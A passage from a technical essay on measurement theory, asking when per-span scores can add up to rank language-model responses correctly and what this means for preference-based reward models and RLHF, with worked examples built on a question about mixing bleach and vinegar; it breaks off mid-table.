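In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave an algebraic version of the theorem for two slots. Its advantage is that it shows where the numbers come from. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) describes the construction and its later refinements.

We start with an answer $a_0$ and an explanation $b_0$, and use a small improvement in the explanation, from $b_0$ to $b_1$, as the unit. We then look for an answer $a_1$ that is better than $a_0$ by exactly one unit, so that $(a_1,b_0) \sim (a_0,b_1)$, then an $a_2$ with $(a_2,b_0) \sim (a_1,b_1)$, and so on. The answers $a_0,a_1,a_2,\dots$ form a standard sequence and receive the scores $0,1,2,\dots$. A smaller unit gives a finer scale. Researchers in the 1970s built scales of loudness this way.

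The procedure needs three things besides a ranking and preferential independence:

- *Solvability.* Each answer that the procedure calls for has to exist. In Luce and Tukey's version, a change in one slot can exactly offset any change in the other.
- *The Archimedean condition.* A standard sequence that stays between two fixed responses must be finite. In other words, no improvement is infinitely larger than another.
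- *Double cancellation.* Without it, steps counted along the answers would not match steps counted along the explanations.

Unrestricted solvability fails even for the loudness of tones, which depends on intensity and frequency. Narens and Luce point out that, because of the limits of hearing, one cannot always match a given tone by adjusting frequency alone. In *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky therefore used a weaker condition, restricted solvability, which requires an exact match to exist only if one version is too good and another is not good enough.

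In Debreu's theorem, continuity serves the same purpose, because if versions vary without gaps from too good to not good enough, one of them must match. The proof is geometric and rests on a result about when three families of curves in a plane can be bent into three families of parallel straight lines (Debreu 1983, a reprint of the paper). For two slots, the families are the lines on which one slot stays fixed, the lines on which the other stays fixed, and the curves of equally good responses.

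Wakker shows that the algebraic version is more general. Wakker also warns against treating continuity as a harmless convenience. No observation can refute continuity when it is the only condition assumed, but in one of Wakker's examples the observations are compatible with each condition separately and not with all of them together.

### Why a third slot helps

Debreu's conditions for three or more slots don't include double cancellation because the other conditions imply it. A short derivation shows which assumption makes this implication hold.

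Suppose that $(a_2,b_1) \sim (a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_3,b_2) \sim (a_2,b_3)$, whatever the warning. We want to show that $(a_3,b_1) \sim (a_1,b_3)$. Find two warnings, $c_0$ and $c_1$, such that going from $c_0$ to $c_1$ is worth exactly as much as going from explanation $b_1$ to $b_2$:

$$(a_1,b_1,c_1) \sim (a_1,b_2,c_0).$$

By assumption $(a_1,b_2,c_0) \sim (a_2,b_1,c_0)$. So going from $c_0$ to $c_1$ is also worth as much as going from answer $a_1$ to $a_2$ next to explanation $b_1$. Because the answer and the warning are independent of the explanation, the same holds next to $b_3$, which gives $(a_2,b_3,c_0) \sim (a_1,b_3,c_1)$. The result is a chain of ties:

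$$(a_3,b_1,c_1) \sim (a_3,b_2,c_0) \sim (a_2,b_3,c_0) \sim (a_1,b_3,c_1).$$

Both ends contain the warning $c_1$, so independence allows us to drop it, and $(a_3,b_1) \sim (a_1,b_3)$.

We can use the warning to compare the other two slots only if two possible warnings differ in score by exactly the right amount. If the only choice is to include one particular warning or leave it out, there may be no such pair.

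### Gorman's shortcut

Gorman proved in 1968 that checking far fewer groups is enough. If two groups of slots overlap, neither contains the other, and both are preferentially independent, then so are their union, their overlap, each part outside the overlap, and those two outside parts together. This again assumes continuity and connected sets of versions, and that each slot matters whatever the other slots contain.

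For a reply with an answer, an explanation and a warning, it would be enough to check two pairs, the answer with the explanation and the explanation with the warning. In a response of ten sentences, checking nine neighbouring pairs would replace checking 1,022 groups. *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach* (Wakker, 1993) notes that von Stengel found problems in how Gorman's proof used a theorem on functional equations, and corrected and generalized the results.

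The shortcut can fail when each span has only a few possible versions. Suppose a reply may open with a greeting, gives a right or wrong answer, and may close with a source. A judge ranks the eight possible replies from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

| | Neither | Greeting only | Source only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Right answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The judge ranks the four combinations of greeting and answer in the same order with or without a source, so the greeting and answer together are independent of the source. The answer and source are likewise independent of the greeting. By Gorman's result, the greeting and source should then be independent of the answer, but they aren't. The judge prefers a greeting to a source when the answer is wrong and the reverse when it is right, perhaps because a source makes a wrong answer more convincing. Checking only neighbouring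 pairs of spans would miss this dependence.

### The finite case

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it can write only finitely many responses. The theorems above don't cover this finite case. Scott set out the exact conditions for it in 1964, and they form an infinite list.

In Fishburn's formulation, take two lists of $m$ responses, $x^1,\dots,x^m$ and $y^1,\dots,y^m$, such that in every slot the same versions occur equally often in both lists. Whatever the span scores are, the two lists then have the same grand total. So if every $x^j$ is at least as good as $y^j$ for $j=1,\dots,m-1$, the last response $x^m$ cannot be better than $y^m$:

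$$x^j \succsim y^j \ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,m-1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y^m \succsim x^m.$$

For $m=2$, the condition is preferential independence of every group of slots, and for $m=3$ it includes double cancellation. A ranking of a finite set has an additive representation if and only if the condition holds for every $m$.

The proof treats every comparison as an inequality or equation in the unknown span scores. The theorem of the alternative, a result from linear algebra, then implies that either some scores satisfy them all, or some combination of the comparisons adds up to the contradiction $0>0$. Such a combination is a violation of one of the conditions. A computer can therefore look for the scores directly for a given set of judgements, so nobody has to work through the list of conditions.

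Scott and Suppes showed in 1958 that no fixed $m$ is enough for tables of every size. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* gives a table that satisfies both preferential independence and double cancellation. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Row 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
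| Row 2 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

It takes four comparisons, three ties and one strict preference, to show that this ranking cannot come from a sum. If it did, the tie at 9 would mean that going from row 0 to row 1 is worth as much as going from column 1 to column 3. The tie at 6 would mean that going from row 0 to row 1 is also worth as much as going from column 0 to column 2. The tie at 24 would mean that going from column 0 to column 2 is worth as much as going from row 2 to row 3. Going from row 2 to row 3 would then be worth as much as going from column 1 to column 3, so row 2 with column 3 would have to tie with row 3 with column 1, but they score 27 and 30.

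Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an example with five elements in 1959, in work on judgements of which events are more probable. It translates directly into a reply with five optional sentences, A to E, each of which is present or absent. A version of it starts from these scores:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 29 | 39 | 60 |

The judge ranks the 32 possible replies by their totals, except that it puts the reply with A, C and D, which totals 77, just ahead of the reply with B and E, which totals 80. No other reply has a total between 77 and 80, so the result is still a ranking.

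Every group of slots is still preferentially independent. Independence restricts comparisons between replies that agree on at least one slot, and these two differ on all five. But the judge also has the following preferences:

- D alone (39) over A and C (38)
- B and C (49) over A and D (48)
- A and E (69) over C and D (68)

Put the score of an absent sentence at zero, which the choice of zero points allows. Whatever the other scores are, adding the three inequalities gives

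$$A+B+C+D+E > 2A+2C+2D,$$

and so $B+E > A+C+D$, the opposite of the judge's exception. No self-contained scores can reproduce the ranking.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that this cannot happen with four or fewer elements. In the five-sentence example, the starting scores get 495 of the 496 comparisons right, so a ranking that satisfies preferential independence but matches no sum exactly can still come close to matching one. In the greeting example, where independence fails, the judge is reacting to something about the reply that a sum leaves out.

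The Archimedean condition is easier to satisfy when there are finitely many responses. A sum can then represent even a judge who puts safety above everything else, so that no amount of style makes up for a dangerous sentence. It only has to give safety more points than all the other slots combined can earn. Fishburn proves that any finite ranking based on strict priorities between slots has an additive representation. Such priorities seem to violate the Archimedean condition, and with continuous quantities they can rule out a sum.

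The scores, however, are no longer unique. If the 5 and the 6 in the bleach table are swapped, the scores 0, 2 and 5.5 for the answers and 0, 1 and 4 for the explanations fit it perfectly. But any number between 5 and 6 would also work in place of 5.5. Two sets of span scores can therefore fit all of a judge's comparisons and still differ in how much a sentence is worth. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite ranking does fix the scores up to a common unit and separate zero points.

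### How well text fits the assumptions

Some slots are closer to continuous than others. A model can phrase an explanation in an enormous number of ways, and one of them may well offset a missing warning almost exactly. The classical theorems might then be a fair approximation, and preferential independence would be strong evidence for a sum. By contrast, a single-token slot often has only a few sensible options, and the difference between "is" and "isn't" may be too large for anything else in the response to offset.

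Free recombination is a harder assumption to meet. A sentence that begins "For the same reason" needs a reason before it, and a pronoun needs something to refer to, so some combinations of spans make no sense. A judge's rankings of those combinations would mostly reflect a dislike of nonsense.

The finite theorem doesn't need all the combinations, since Fishburn states it for any finite subset of a product set. The price is that gaps make violations harder to find. In one of Fishburn's exercises, only $2m$ of the $m^2$ possible pairs exist:

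$$(1,1),(2,2),\dots,(m,m) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,2),(2,3),\dots,(m-1,m),(m,1).$$

The numbers can stand for $m$ answers and $m$ explanations, where each explanation fits only certain answers. A judge likes all the pairs equally except $(m,1)$, which they like better. Each half of the list uses every answer and every explanation once, so if the scores are sums, the two halves have equal totals. If the other pairs all tie, $(m,1)$ must then tie as well, which contradicts the judge's preference. Every condition that involves fewer than $m$ comparisons still holds, so with 50 answers it takes 50 comparisons to show that no sum fits.

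If no span occurs in more than one response, any ranking can be reproduced by summing span scores, because each response's whole score can go on its opening span, with zero on the rest. Ordinary preference data split into sentence-length spans is close to this case, since people and models rarely write the same long sentence twice. An exact fit to such data would not be evidence that a sentence keeps its value in another response, because testing that requires spans that occur in more than one response.

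Wakker's 1993 paper shows that the classical theorems can fail on a set with gaps, even if the set is connected and the spans vary continuously, and that several published proofs had assumed otherwise. The usual argument is to find scores for one region where all combinations exist, then for an overlapping region, and to adjust the unit and zero points until the scores agree on the overlap. But scores that work within each region may still rank two responses from different regions incorrectly.

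In Wakker's counterexample, each option has three numerical components, and the options form two blocks. In the first block, the first component is at most 0 and the other two can be as high as 9. In the second block, the first component can be as high as 18 and the other two are at most 0. The ranking orders options by the sum of their components, except that in the first block any part of the sum above 9 counts only half. So $(-1,8,8)$, whose sum of 15 counts as 12, ties with $(16,-2,-2)$, whose sum is 12.

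The ranking satisfies all the usual conditions, including independence. The options with sums above 9 in the two blocks have no component in common, so independence never applies to a comparison between them. The ranking still has no additive representation, because the lower-ranked options already fix how the scores in the two blocks relate. Text could easily produce such a pattern. A poem and a technical explanation may both be excellent replies to a prompt without sharing a sentence, and a sum that ranks correctly within each type may misrank a poem against an explanation.

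The theorem extends to some incomplete sets. Wakker proves that it essentially holds for options whose components are ordered from best to worst, if one leaves out the very best and very worst options. A list of recommendations with the strongest first might qualify, but most prose would not. In 1974, Jaffray found exact conditions for any countable subset of a product set. These would cover every possible text, but Gonzales, in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, calls them hardly testable.

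### Replies of different lengths

The theorems assume a fixed number of slots. The simplest way to fit responses with different numbers of spans is to count "left out" as a version of a span, as with the missing warning in the bleach replies. This works when each slot has a role, such as answer, explanation or warning, but works badly when slots are just positions. Inserting a sentence at the start of a response moves every later sentence to a new slot, where its score may be quite different. The two versions may then have no slot in which they agree, even though they share nearly all their text.

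Scores that ignore position would avoid this, but they would give every ordering of the same spans the same total. With single words as spans, "the dog bit the man" would tie with "the man bit the dog". When replies can vary in length, a score of zero also has a meaning, because it is equivalent to leaving the span out. Adding a sentence with a positive score must therefore improve every reply that has room for it, including one that already makes the same point in other words.

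### Continuous yardsticks

When only some components vary continuously, they can sometimes be used to scale the scores of the others. Gonzales proves that two solvable components are enough, given preferential independence, the Archimedean condition, and the Thomsen condition between those two. With three solvable components, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary. The other components may all be discrete. The motivating case is medical decisions, where length of life and money vary continuously but states of health do not. Counterexamples show that one solvable component is too few, and that with two, independence alone is not enough.

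The continuous components could be things other than spans, such as the price of a reply and the time a user waits for it. A judge could say how much cheaper a reply without the warning would have to be to seem equally good. Independence then requires this discount to be the same whatever the answer and explanation are. This condition is stronger than independence among the spans alone, and it rules out cases like the one with five optional sentences.

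Price and waiting time must also affect the score enough to offset changes in the text. Suppose that together they can change a reply's score by at most 2 points, and the spans contribute the scores in Gonzales's table of four rows and four columns, where any two different scores are at least 3 points apart. Independence holds, and so does the Thomsen condition for price and time, but there is no additive representation because no discount is large enough to offset a change in the text. Gonzales excludes such cases by requiring that, for every discrete slot but one, a chain of exact compensations connect any two versions. A further condition covers changes too large for price and time to offset directly. The chain may break where the content matters most, for example if a user would reject a reply recommending bleach with vinegar whatever its price.

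## Is a sum that ranks responses correctly enough for training on expected reward?

Debreu's theorem and related theorems concern sums that rank single responses correctly. Reinforcement learning compares policies, and a policy is a lottery over responses because it gives each possible response a probability. To rank lotteries correctly by their average reward, the gaps between rewards must be in the right proportions, in addition to the rewards being in the right order.

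Suppose a reply has two spans, each either good (quality 3) or bad (quality 1), and the reply is worth the product of the two qualities. The sum of the two qualities' logarithms ranks the four possible replies correctly.

| Reply | Value | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 9 | 2.20 |
| Good, bad | 3 | 1.10 |
| Bad, good | 3 | 1.10 |
| Bad, bad | 1 | 0 |

Policy A writes good-good or bad-bad with equal odds, so its average value is 5. Policy B writes good-bad or bad-good with equal odds, so its average value is 3. The average sum of logarithms is 1.10 for both, so training on it does not favor A. If A writes good-good only 45% of the time, its average value is still 4.6, but its average sum falls to 0.99, below B's, so training on the sum favors B.

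No other sum solves the problem. The judge likes the two mixed replies equally, so any sum that ranks the replies correctly must score both mixed replies exactly halfway between the worst and the best.

### When the right order is enough

A correct ranking identifies the best response, so the gaps between scores would not matter if training could make a model write that response to every prompt every time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a designer who wants one particular behaviour can give +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for any other. For text, one could give +1 to each span that matches the best response in its position, and those scores would also be self-contained.

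Training usually stops short of that point. Under the drift penalty, the best policy still writes worse responses sometimes, and the gaps between rewards determine how often. In the example, suppose the reference model writes all four replies equally often and the penalty has weight $\beta = 4$. For a fair comparison, we stretch the sum so it also gives 1 to the worst reply and 9 to the best. It then gives the mixed replies 5 instead of 3.

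| Reward used in training | Good-good | One good, one bad | Bad-bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Stretched sum | 53% | 39% | 7% |

The other difficulty is that one network answers every prompt, so improving its responses to one prompt can make its responses to another worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports that, of 100 validation examples followed through a DPO run, 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

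They also prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model if its only data is which response is better in each pair. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a request for a poem. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

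In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) similarly conclude that even unlimited, noise-free comparisons collected during training can rule out approximately optimal solutions. They find that the limitation mainly affects robust strategies, which include most reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking. This may be why it has mattered less for instruction-following and safety training.

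### Three sources of a scale

Debreu's paper proving the additive utility theorem covers three situations in which preferences fix a cardinal scale, one on which differences are meaningful. The options may be uncertain, as with gambles; the choice itself may be uncertain, as when a judge picks the same reply only 73% of the time; or the options may be made up of independent factors. Debreu analyses all three with the same geometric result.

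The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is the standard result on preferences between lotteries. It assumes that a judge can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons are transitive. It also assumes that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order (independence), and that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Under these assumptions, the judge ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

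Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe how to construct this utility. The best response has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any other response is the probability $p$ at which the judge is indifferent between that response and a gamble that yields the best response with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. In the example, a mixed reply has a utility of 0.25, because $0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 1 = 3$.

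The same judge could produce a different scale in each of Debreu's three situations:

| Source of the scale | What the judge does | Mixed reply, if worst = 0 and best = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Accepts a 25% chance of good-good (otherwise bad-bad) in exchange for a mixed reply | 0.25 |
| Choice probabilities | Picks good-good over a mixed reply 73% of the time, and a mixed reply over bad-bad 95% of the time (log-odds of 1 and 3) | 0.75 |
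| Independent factors | Likes good-bad and bad-good equally | 0.5 |

These behaviours don't contradict each other. All three scales rank the replies in the same order, but they space them differently.

Economists have long disagreed about how these scales relate. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) describes the view of Maurice Allais, a prominent critic of expected utility, that analysing risky choice requires both a cardinal utility for certain outcomes and a separate account of attitudes to uncertainty. Quiggin also quotes Wakker, who calls it disputable to apply a utility scale derived from gambles to decisions without risk. Selden credits Kihlstrom and Mirman with separating attitudes to risk from the ranking of bundles of goods. Similarly, two developers could rank every response the same way but disagree about how many mediocre answers they would trade for one excellent answer and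 one dangerous one.

The full RLHF objective is not an expected utility over responses, because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the drift penalty is not. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) studies a related term, a bonus for randomness in the policy. It reconciles this bonus with expected utility by applying the independence condition to randomness in the environment but not to the policy's own randomness.

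### Fishburn's condition

In 1965, Fishburn showed that the utility for gambles is itself a sum only if the judge is indifferent between any two gambles that give every span the same marginal distribution, and that this condition, often called additive independence, is also sufficient. A span's marginal distribution is the probability of each of its versions, ignoring what the other spans contain. Policies A and B have the same marginal distributions, because each span is good half the time under both, so a judge who meets the condition must be indifferent between them.

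A sum requires this because its average is the sum of the averages of its terms. That average therefore depends on how often each version of a span occurs, not on which versions occur together.

If all spans combine freely, the condition is also sufficient, and it only needs to hold for 50-50 gambles. With two slots, it becomes

$$\tfrac12(a,c) + \tfrac12(b,d) \;\sim\; \tfrac12(a,d) + \tfrac12(b,c).$$

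In terms of the utility $U$, this means that

$$U(a,c) = U(a,d) + U(b,c) - U(b,d).$$

If $b$ and $d$ are a fixed baseline, the right-hand side is a number that depends on $a$ plus a number that depends on $c$, which is the sum we wanted. For longer replies, the same step works one slot at a time. The argument doesn't need a third slot, continuous variation or an infinite list of conditions, because the probabilities provide the fine gradations that the spans lack.

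This condition is much stronger than preferential independence, which the product example satisfies. In the bleach and vinegar example, suppose one policy sends half of users "No" with the chlorine sentence and the other half "Yes" with the remark about household cleaners. A second policy swaps the explanations, so every user gets either a correct answer or a mention of the gas, but not both. A judge whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between the two policies.

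Fishburn's own example is about income over two years. One gamble gives an equal chance of \$5,000 in both years or \$100,000 in both. The other gives \$5,000 in one year and \$100,000 in the other, with an equal chance of either order. Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble, but thinks indifference is more reasonable when the factors are of different kinds. So the indifference that a sum requires seems less plausible for sentences that all serve the same purpose than for, say, an answer's accuracy and its formatting.

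If some combinations of spans don't exist, 50-50 gambles may miss a violation. In the earlier example of answers and explanations that fit only certain partners, suppose there are three of each and the possible pairs are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1). The judge prefers (3,1) to the other five, which it considers equally good. Swapping the explanations of two pairs that differ in both parts always produces at least one pair that doesn't exist, so 50-50 gambles can't show a violation. But an equal chance of each of the first three pairs has the same marginal distributions as an equal chance of each of the last three, and the judge prefers the latter. Fishburn shows that the full condition is still sufficient for a sum for any finite set of options.

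Using a single scoring function for every position requires a further condition. Fishburn proves that if the judge ranks distributions over the versions of a span the same way in every position, the positions can share one function, with a separate weight for each position. Fishburn considers conditions of this kind doubtful in most situations.

### The scale behind Bradley-Terry rewards

Reward models get their scale from choice probabilities. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, but doubling every reward or taking its logarithm would change them.

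A sum of span scores must therefore match the preference on the log-odds scale. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer explain how this differs from matching only the order, using the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. Conjoint measurement (the theory behind Luce and Tukey's theorem) allows any rescaling of the data that preserves order, if the result is additive. The Rasch model fixes the scale in advance by assuming that the log-odds of a person answering a test item correctly equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness.

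In the bleach replies, replacing "Better not." with "No, never mix them." must therefore change the log-odds by the same amount whichever explanation accompanies it. Suppose people prefer "No" 73% of the time when both replies mention household cleaners, but only 60% of the time when both mention chlorine gas. People prefer "No" more often in both cases, so preferential independence holds. But the log-odds differ (1.0 and 0.4), so no self-contained scores can reproduce both probabilities.

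The two scales can be close in practice. Perline and colleagues analysed the parole records of 490 people on nine yes-or-no items, such as whether a person had a history of drug use. The Rasch estimates correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items with those from a program that searched for the best additive rescaling. But for six of the nine items, a test rejected the assumption that an item has the same easiness for people with low and high scores, so the good overall fit had concealed interactions.

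The log-odds scale may also differ from the scale of expected value. Suppose a judge in the product example chooses between two replies with probabilities proportional to their values. The judge picks good-good over a mixed reply $9/(9+3) = 75\%$ of the time, and a mixed reply over bad-bad $3/(3+1) = 75\%$ of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly if the reward is the logarithm of the value. This reward is exactly additive, but it gives the same expected reward to policy A, worth 5, and policy B, worth 3.

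*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that judgements of quality have logistic noise, with its scale set to 1. Rewards are therefore measured in units of the judges' noise. Correcting a spelling mistake that 99% of people notice adds 4.6 to the reward, while choosing the safe one of two dosages adds 0.4 if only 60% of people can tell which is safe. The rewards match expected value only if the noise, measured in units of value, is the same size for every comparison.

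Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which nearly all judges prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly all prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each response.

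### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum measured the gaps directly by collecting more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace one response with a better one. The Bradley-Terry model's assumptions imply that these amounts should follow a logistic distribution, but they were more concentrated around the centre and had thinner tails. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than DPO's, though the comparison favours that model because DPO's rewards were never meant to be payments.

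Their best test uses pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, so people can judge each model as a whole. In 90% of 401 cases, training on payments favoured the model that people preferred, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

In ordinary chatbot training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On style, training on payments did worse, at 55.6% compared with 66.7% for DPO. One would expect this pattern if the gaps mainly affect which improvements a model gives up.

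The payments were hypothetical. Asking what someone would pay treats money as another factor in the option, so it measures trade-offs between factors, and the scale for trade-offs isn't automatically the scale for gambles. Whitfill and Slocum assume that value rises in proportion to money, which makes the two scales the same. Under that assumption, enough data on payments would always identify the best model. They also prove that a preference between models determines the rewards except for one unit shared by all prompts and a separate zero point for each prompt. Data from one prompt at a time can't provide the shared unit.

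### Rewards that arrive step by step

Related theorems give conditions under which rewards that arrive one step at a time can represent a preference between whole sequences of steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider a process that moves from state to state, and a judge whose preferences between lotteries over these sequences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. They then add further conditions.

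The first is memorylessness. If two lotteries over continuations start from the same state, the judge's preference between them must not depend on how the process reached that state. This holds if and only if the utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0,$$

where $t$ is a step and $\tau$ is everything after it. The reason is that putting $t$ in front of every continuation doesn't change how the judge ranks lotteries over them. Two utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in their zero point, here shifted by $r(t)$, and their unit, here multiplied by $m(t)$.

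The product example has this form if the state records only the position in the reply. Let both openings have $r = 0$, with $m = 1$ for a good opening and $m = 1/3$ for a bad one. Let a good continuation be worth 9 and a bad one 3. A bad opening with a good continuation is then worth $0 + \tfrac13 \times 9 = 3$, as in the product example. The judge ranks gambles over continuations the same way after either opening, but the choice of continuation matters three times as much after a good opening.

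To get a plain sum, where $m(t) = 1$, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, which they call additivity. It applies to two lotteries that each have a branch with probability $p$, where the two branches begin with the same steps but continue differently. The remaining branches can be anything. Replacing the shared beginning with another that leads to the same state must not change which lottery the judge prefers.

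If the state records only the position, this condition implies Fishburn's. Start from a trivial case of indifference, in which both sides contain the same two replies:

$$\tfrac12(b,c) + \tfrac12(b,d) \;\sim\; \tfrac12(b,d) + \tfrac12(b,c).$$

Now replace the opening $b$ with $a$ in the first reply on each side. Additivity says that the judge remains indifferent, so

$$\tfrac12(a,c) + \tfrac12(b,d) \;\sim\; \tfrac12(a,d) + \tfrac12(b,c).$$

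In the product example, with $a$ and $c$ good and $b$ and $d$ bad, the left side is worth 5 and the right side 3, so additivity fails.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, covers discounted and undiscounted rewards with a single condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For any lotteries $A$ and $B$ and any step $t$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

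Putting $t$ in front of both lotteries multiplies their difference in utility by $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the judge doesn't care which of two equally likely histories gets the extra step.

The Markov Reward Theorem in that paper, which also has a computer-checked proof, states that the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and this fifth one hold if and only if

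$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$. The reward depends only on the latest step and is unique apart from its unit. Allowing $\gamma(t)$ to be any non-negative number makes the fifth condition equivalent to memorylessness, and requiring it to be 1 makes it equivalent to additivity. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the fifth condition as a property of the utility function itself.

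### How much of the text the state contains

How restrictive these conditions are depends on what counts as the state. For a language model, the natural choice is the prompt and all the text so far. With that choice, the conditions require only that preferences over complete responses fit expected utility theory.

This is because additivity lets us replace one beginning with another that leads to the same state, but only one path leads from the prompt to any given partial text. The conditions also cover fragments that start partway through a response, but if we only have preferences between complete responses, we can choose the utilities of fragments freely. Every condition holds if we use the telescoping construction and set a fragment's utility to the value at its end minus the value at its start.

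Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove a theorem about utilities of this kind, which arise when a judge cares only about the state in which a process ends and not the path to it, as in chess. If the state is the whole text so far, the final state of a response contains its entire path, so every judge of complete responses meets this condition.

The conditions begin to matter when the state leaves something out. Suppose the judge wants a reply to stay in one language, but the state records only the position. The judge then prefers an English continuation after an English opening and a French one after a French opening, so even memorylessness fails. If the state also records the opening's language, the conflict disappears. The opening can earn 0, and the continuation can earn 2 if it matches that language and 0 if it doesn't.

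| What the state contains | What additivity demands of preferences over complete replies | Does the one-language judge satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text so far | Nothing beyond expected utility | Yes |
| Position and language of the opening | Swapping openings in the same language never changes a preference between lotteries | Yes |
| Position only | Indifference between lotteries with the same marginal distributions | No |

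*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a result of the same type about sets of acceptable policies. In any finite environment, no reward that depends only on the latest state can express every division of policies into good and bad. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses a case in which an agent must act differently in two states but may choose which action to take in which state. This requirement is the reverse of the one-language judge's, and it violates the fifth condition.

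In another case from that paper, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a large penalty for variance in the total. The best choice is the opposite of the first number, so the agent has to remember that number. Adding the missing information to the state fixes both cases. A span scorer that reads a sentence without its context can't use this fix, because it never receives that information.

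## What goes wrong when spans depend on one another, and what weaker forms remain?

When the value of one span depends on another, scoring each span alone can rank two responses in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but misjudge how much better one is. Rescaling the response values, for example by taking logarithms, sometimes allows span scores to add up to totals that rank responses correctly. This doesn't work if changing the context reverses the judge's preference between two versions of a span.

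### Six kinds of dependence

The tables below give invented scores for replies to the question about bleach and vinegar. We start with a judge who dislikes replies that contradict themselves.

| | "Vinegar makes bleach give off chlorine gas." | "Both are common household cleaners." |
|---|---|---|
| "No, never mix them." | 5 | 3.5 |
| "Yes, that works well." | 0 | 1 |

The chlorine sentence is the better explanation after "No" but the worse one after "Yes". Because of this reversal, no self-contained span scores can fit the ranking on any scale.

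Repetition can be milder. Suppose a reply that says "No" may end with a further mention of the danger.

| | No closing sentence | "The mixture gives off a toxic gas." |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation left out | 3 | 5 |
| Chlorine sentence | 5 | 5.5 |

Either sentence alone adds 2 to the score of a bare "No", but together they add only 2.5. A sum can still reproduce the order, since giving each sentence one point makes the totals 0, 1, 1 and 2. A less patient judge might give the reply with both sentences a total score of 4.5. Adding the closing sentence would then raise the score of a reply that hasn't mentioned the gas and lower the score of one that has, and rescaling the scores could not remove that reversal.

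Some reasons help only one answer. An examiner might give credit for an explanation only if it supports a correct answer.

| | Explanation left out | Chlorine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "No, never mix them." | 3 | 5 |
| "Yes, that works well." | 0 | 0 |

No preference reverses here, but a sum still can't fit the order, because the chlorine sentence would have to score both more than a missing explanation and exactly the same. Rescaling doesn't help, because it can't break a tie. The failure is slight, though, since a sum would fit if the examiner gave 0.01 for the chlorine sentence after "Yes".

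A single fatal error can reduce the value of everything else. Suppose dangerous advice cuts a reply's score by 90%.

| | Answer only | With chlorine sentence | With chlorine sentence and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, never mix them." | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| "Yes, that works well." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum, so self-contained scores can get the order right. But on the original scale, the two extra sentences add 3 points after "No" and 0.3 after "Yes". A self-contained reward is the same in both places, so training can put too much weight on polishing dangerous advice. If the error cut every score in the bottom row to zero, those responses would tie, and no rescaling would let self-contained scores reproduce the order.

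A weak sentence can lower the score of a strong reply. Suppose the judge scores a reply by averaging the quality of its sentences, with 3 for "No", 0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for the remark about household cleaners.

| | Answer only | With remark about cleaners |
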